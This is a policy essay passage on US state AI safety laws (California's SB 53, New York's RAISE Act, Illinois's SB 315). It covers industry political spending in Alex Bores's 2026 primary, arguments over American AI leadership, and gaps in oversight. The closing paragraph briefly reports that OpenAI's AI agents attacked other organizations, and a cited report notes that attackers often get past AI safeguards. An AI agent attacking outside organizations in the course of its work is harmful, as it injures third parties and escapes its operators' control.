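Safety oversight depends on three state governments, and until January 2027 it depends mostly on California's. California's legislature could repeal or weaken SB 53 with an ordinary bill. Governor Newsom, who signed it, leaves office in January 2027, and the main sponsors of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act ran for Congress in 2026.

State safety oversight can depend heavily on which bill a legislature picks. In Illinois, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a rival to SB 315 in February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would have protected developers from liability for critical harms caused by their models if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Developers who met these conditions would have escaped liability even if they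 had been careless. Had this bill passed instead of SB 315, other states might have copied it.

The small number of legislators involved also makes them easy to pressure. The clearest case is Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the political group Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Before the vote, Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from trying to regulate AI (Fortune, 2026).

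Groups that favor AI safety laws, including one backed by Anthropic, then spent $19 million to help Bores. He lost on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another Democratic assemblymember, who won 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, as Axios notes, and he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. He told both companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

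The result is poor evidence that money defeated AI regulation. Lasher was the favorite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash to them brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin worked on SB 53 and is not neutral, but the Associated Press's *Mamdani proves his power in New York House races* (2026) also concluded that Lasher's victory "settled little" about AI.

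The campaign may have targeted other politicians more than Manhattan's voters. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that it warned legislators not to lead a push for regulation without the industry's input. Pritzker still signed Illinois's SB 315 less than two weeks after the primary. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported that bill, so its passage does not show whether legislators would defy them. Political spending may mainly keep safety laws within limits the largest developers accept, rather than prevent them.

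The defense of Bores, the RAISE Act's author, exposed another weakness because Anthropic, one of the companies the Act will regulate, helped pay for it. Lasher suggested during a debate that Bores would be beholden to the technology companies supporting him. If political support for state oversight depends heavily on one developer's money, it could shrink when that developer's interests change.

### Whether American leadership is safer

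Some people argue that the world is safer if American companies lead in AI, because American courts, laws and a free press hold companies to account. The state laws give this claim some support. Under SB 53, an American developer's safety duties do not depend on who is president, and an elected state official can enforce them without the White House's permission.

That claim is much weaker than saying that American AI is safe or that its Chinese rivals are unregulated. According to Brookings, China requires companies to register algorithms and pass security assessments for some generative AI. Brookings describes China's system as more prescriptive and centralized, while California relies on disclosure. A government that can order a company to stop has more direct control than Cal OES does, although it may use that control for censorship. American law is better at letting outsiders see and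 criticize what a company says about its risks. Neither fact shows which country's next model is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

The claim that American leadership is safer because of legal oversight is also in tension with Thierer's use of competition with China to oppose state rules. Removing that oversight to protect the lead would remove part of the reason for wanting the lead. Someone who accepts this claim could still consistently favor replacing the state laws with strong federal ones. Calvin adds in The New Republic that some of the companies lobbying hardest against state laws, such as Meta, are not focused on the kinds of AI that matter most for national security.

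The claim is weakest for military AI, where an American lead may matter most. State oversight barely applies there, so it cannot be the reason to trust that lead.

### Oversight that exists and oversight that suffices

The laws' supporters mostly defend them as a beginning. Ziosi and colleagues support SB 53's emphasis on gathering evidence because governments that regulate too early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. In their Carnegie report, they say California must still prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make models improve too quickly for any yearly review to keep up. AEI, which is usually more skeptical of regulation, accepts mandatory transparency as a way to hold developers to their safety commitments.

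CSIS calls the state laws a "strategic asset" on which Washington can build, but it considers the measures that most governments accept to be a minimum. It cites a rating by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the best company scored only 34 percent for risk management. It also cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which warned that skilled attackers can often get past current safeguards. Requiring weak practices by law would not by itself improve them.

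Thierer and Wisor criticize the arrangement from opposite sides. Thierer thinks a few states already have too much influence over a national industry. Wisor, who helped shape the Illinois law, wants outside experts to judge whether a model is ready for release. Both criticisms can be right, because a state can influence companies nationwide and still have little power over the risk.

Since 1 January 2026, developers have had continuing legal duties in California, and an official can punish them for breaking those duties, whatever the White House's policy. That is enough to support the federalism argument's claim that oversight exists. Oversight is sufficient only if officials are likely to learn of a serious danger, can check what the company tells them, and can act before people are hurt. The incident rules leave out most near misses, California and New York have no routine inspections or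 audits, and Bonta had to rely on older laws to sue OpenAI after its agents had already attacked other organizations. Illinois will improve the checking of what companies report from 2028, but none of the three laws lets an official stop the release of a dangerous model.
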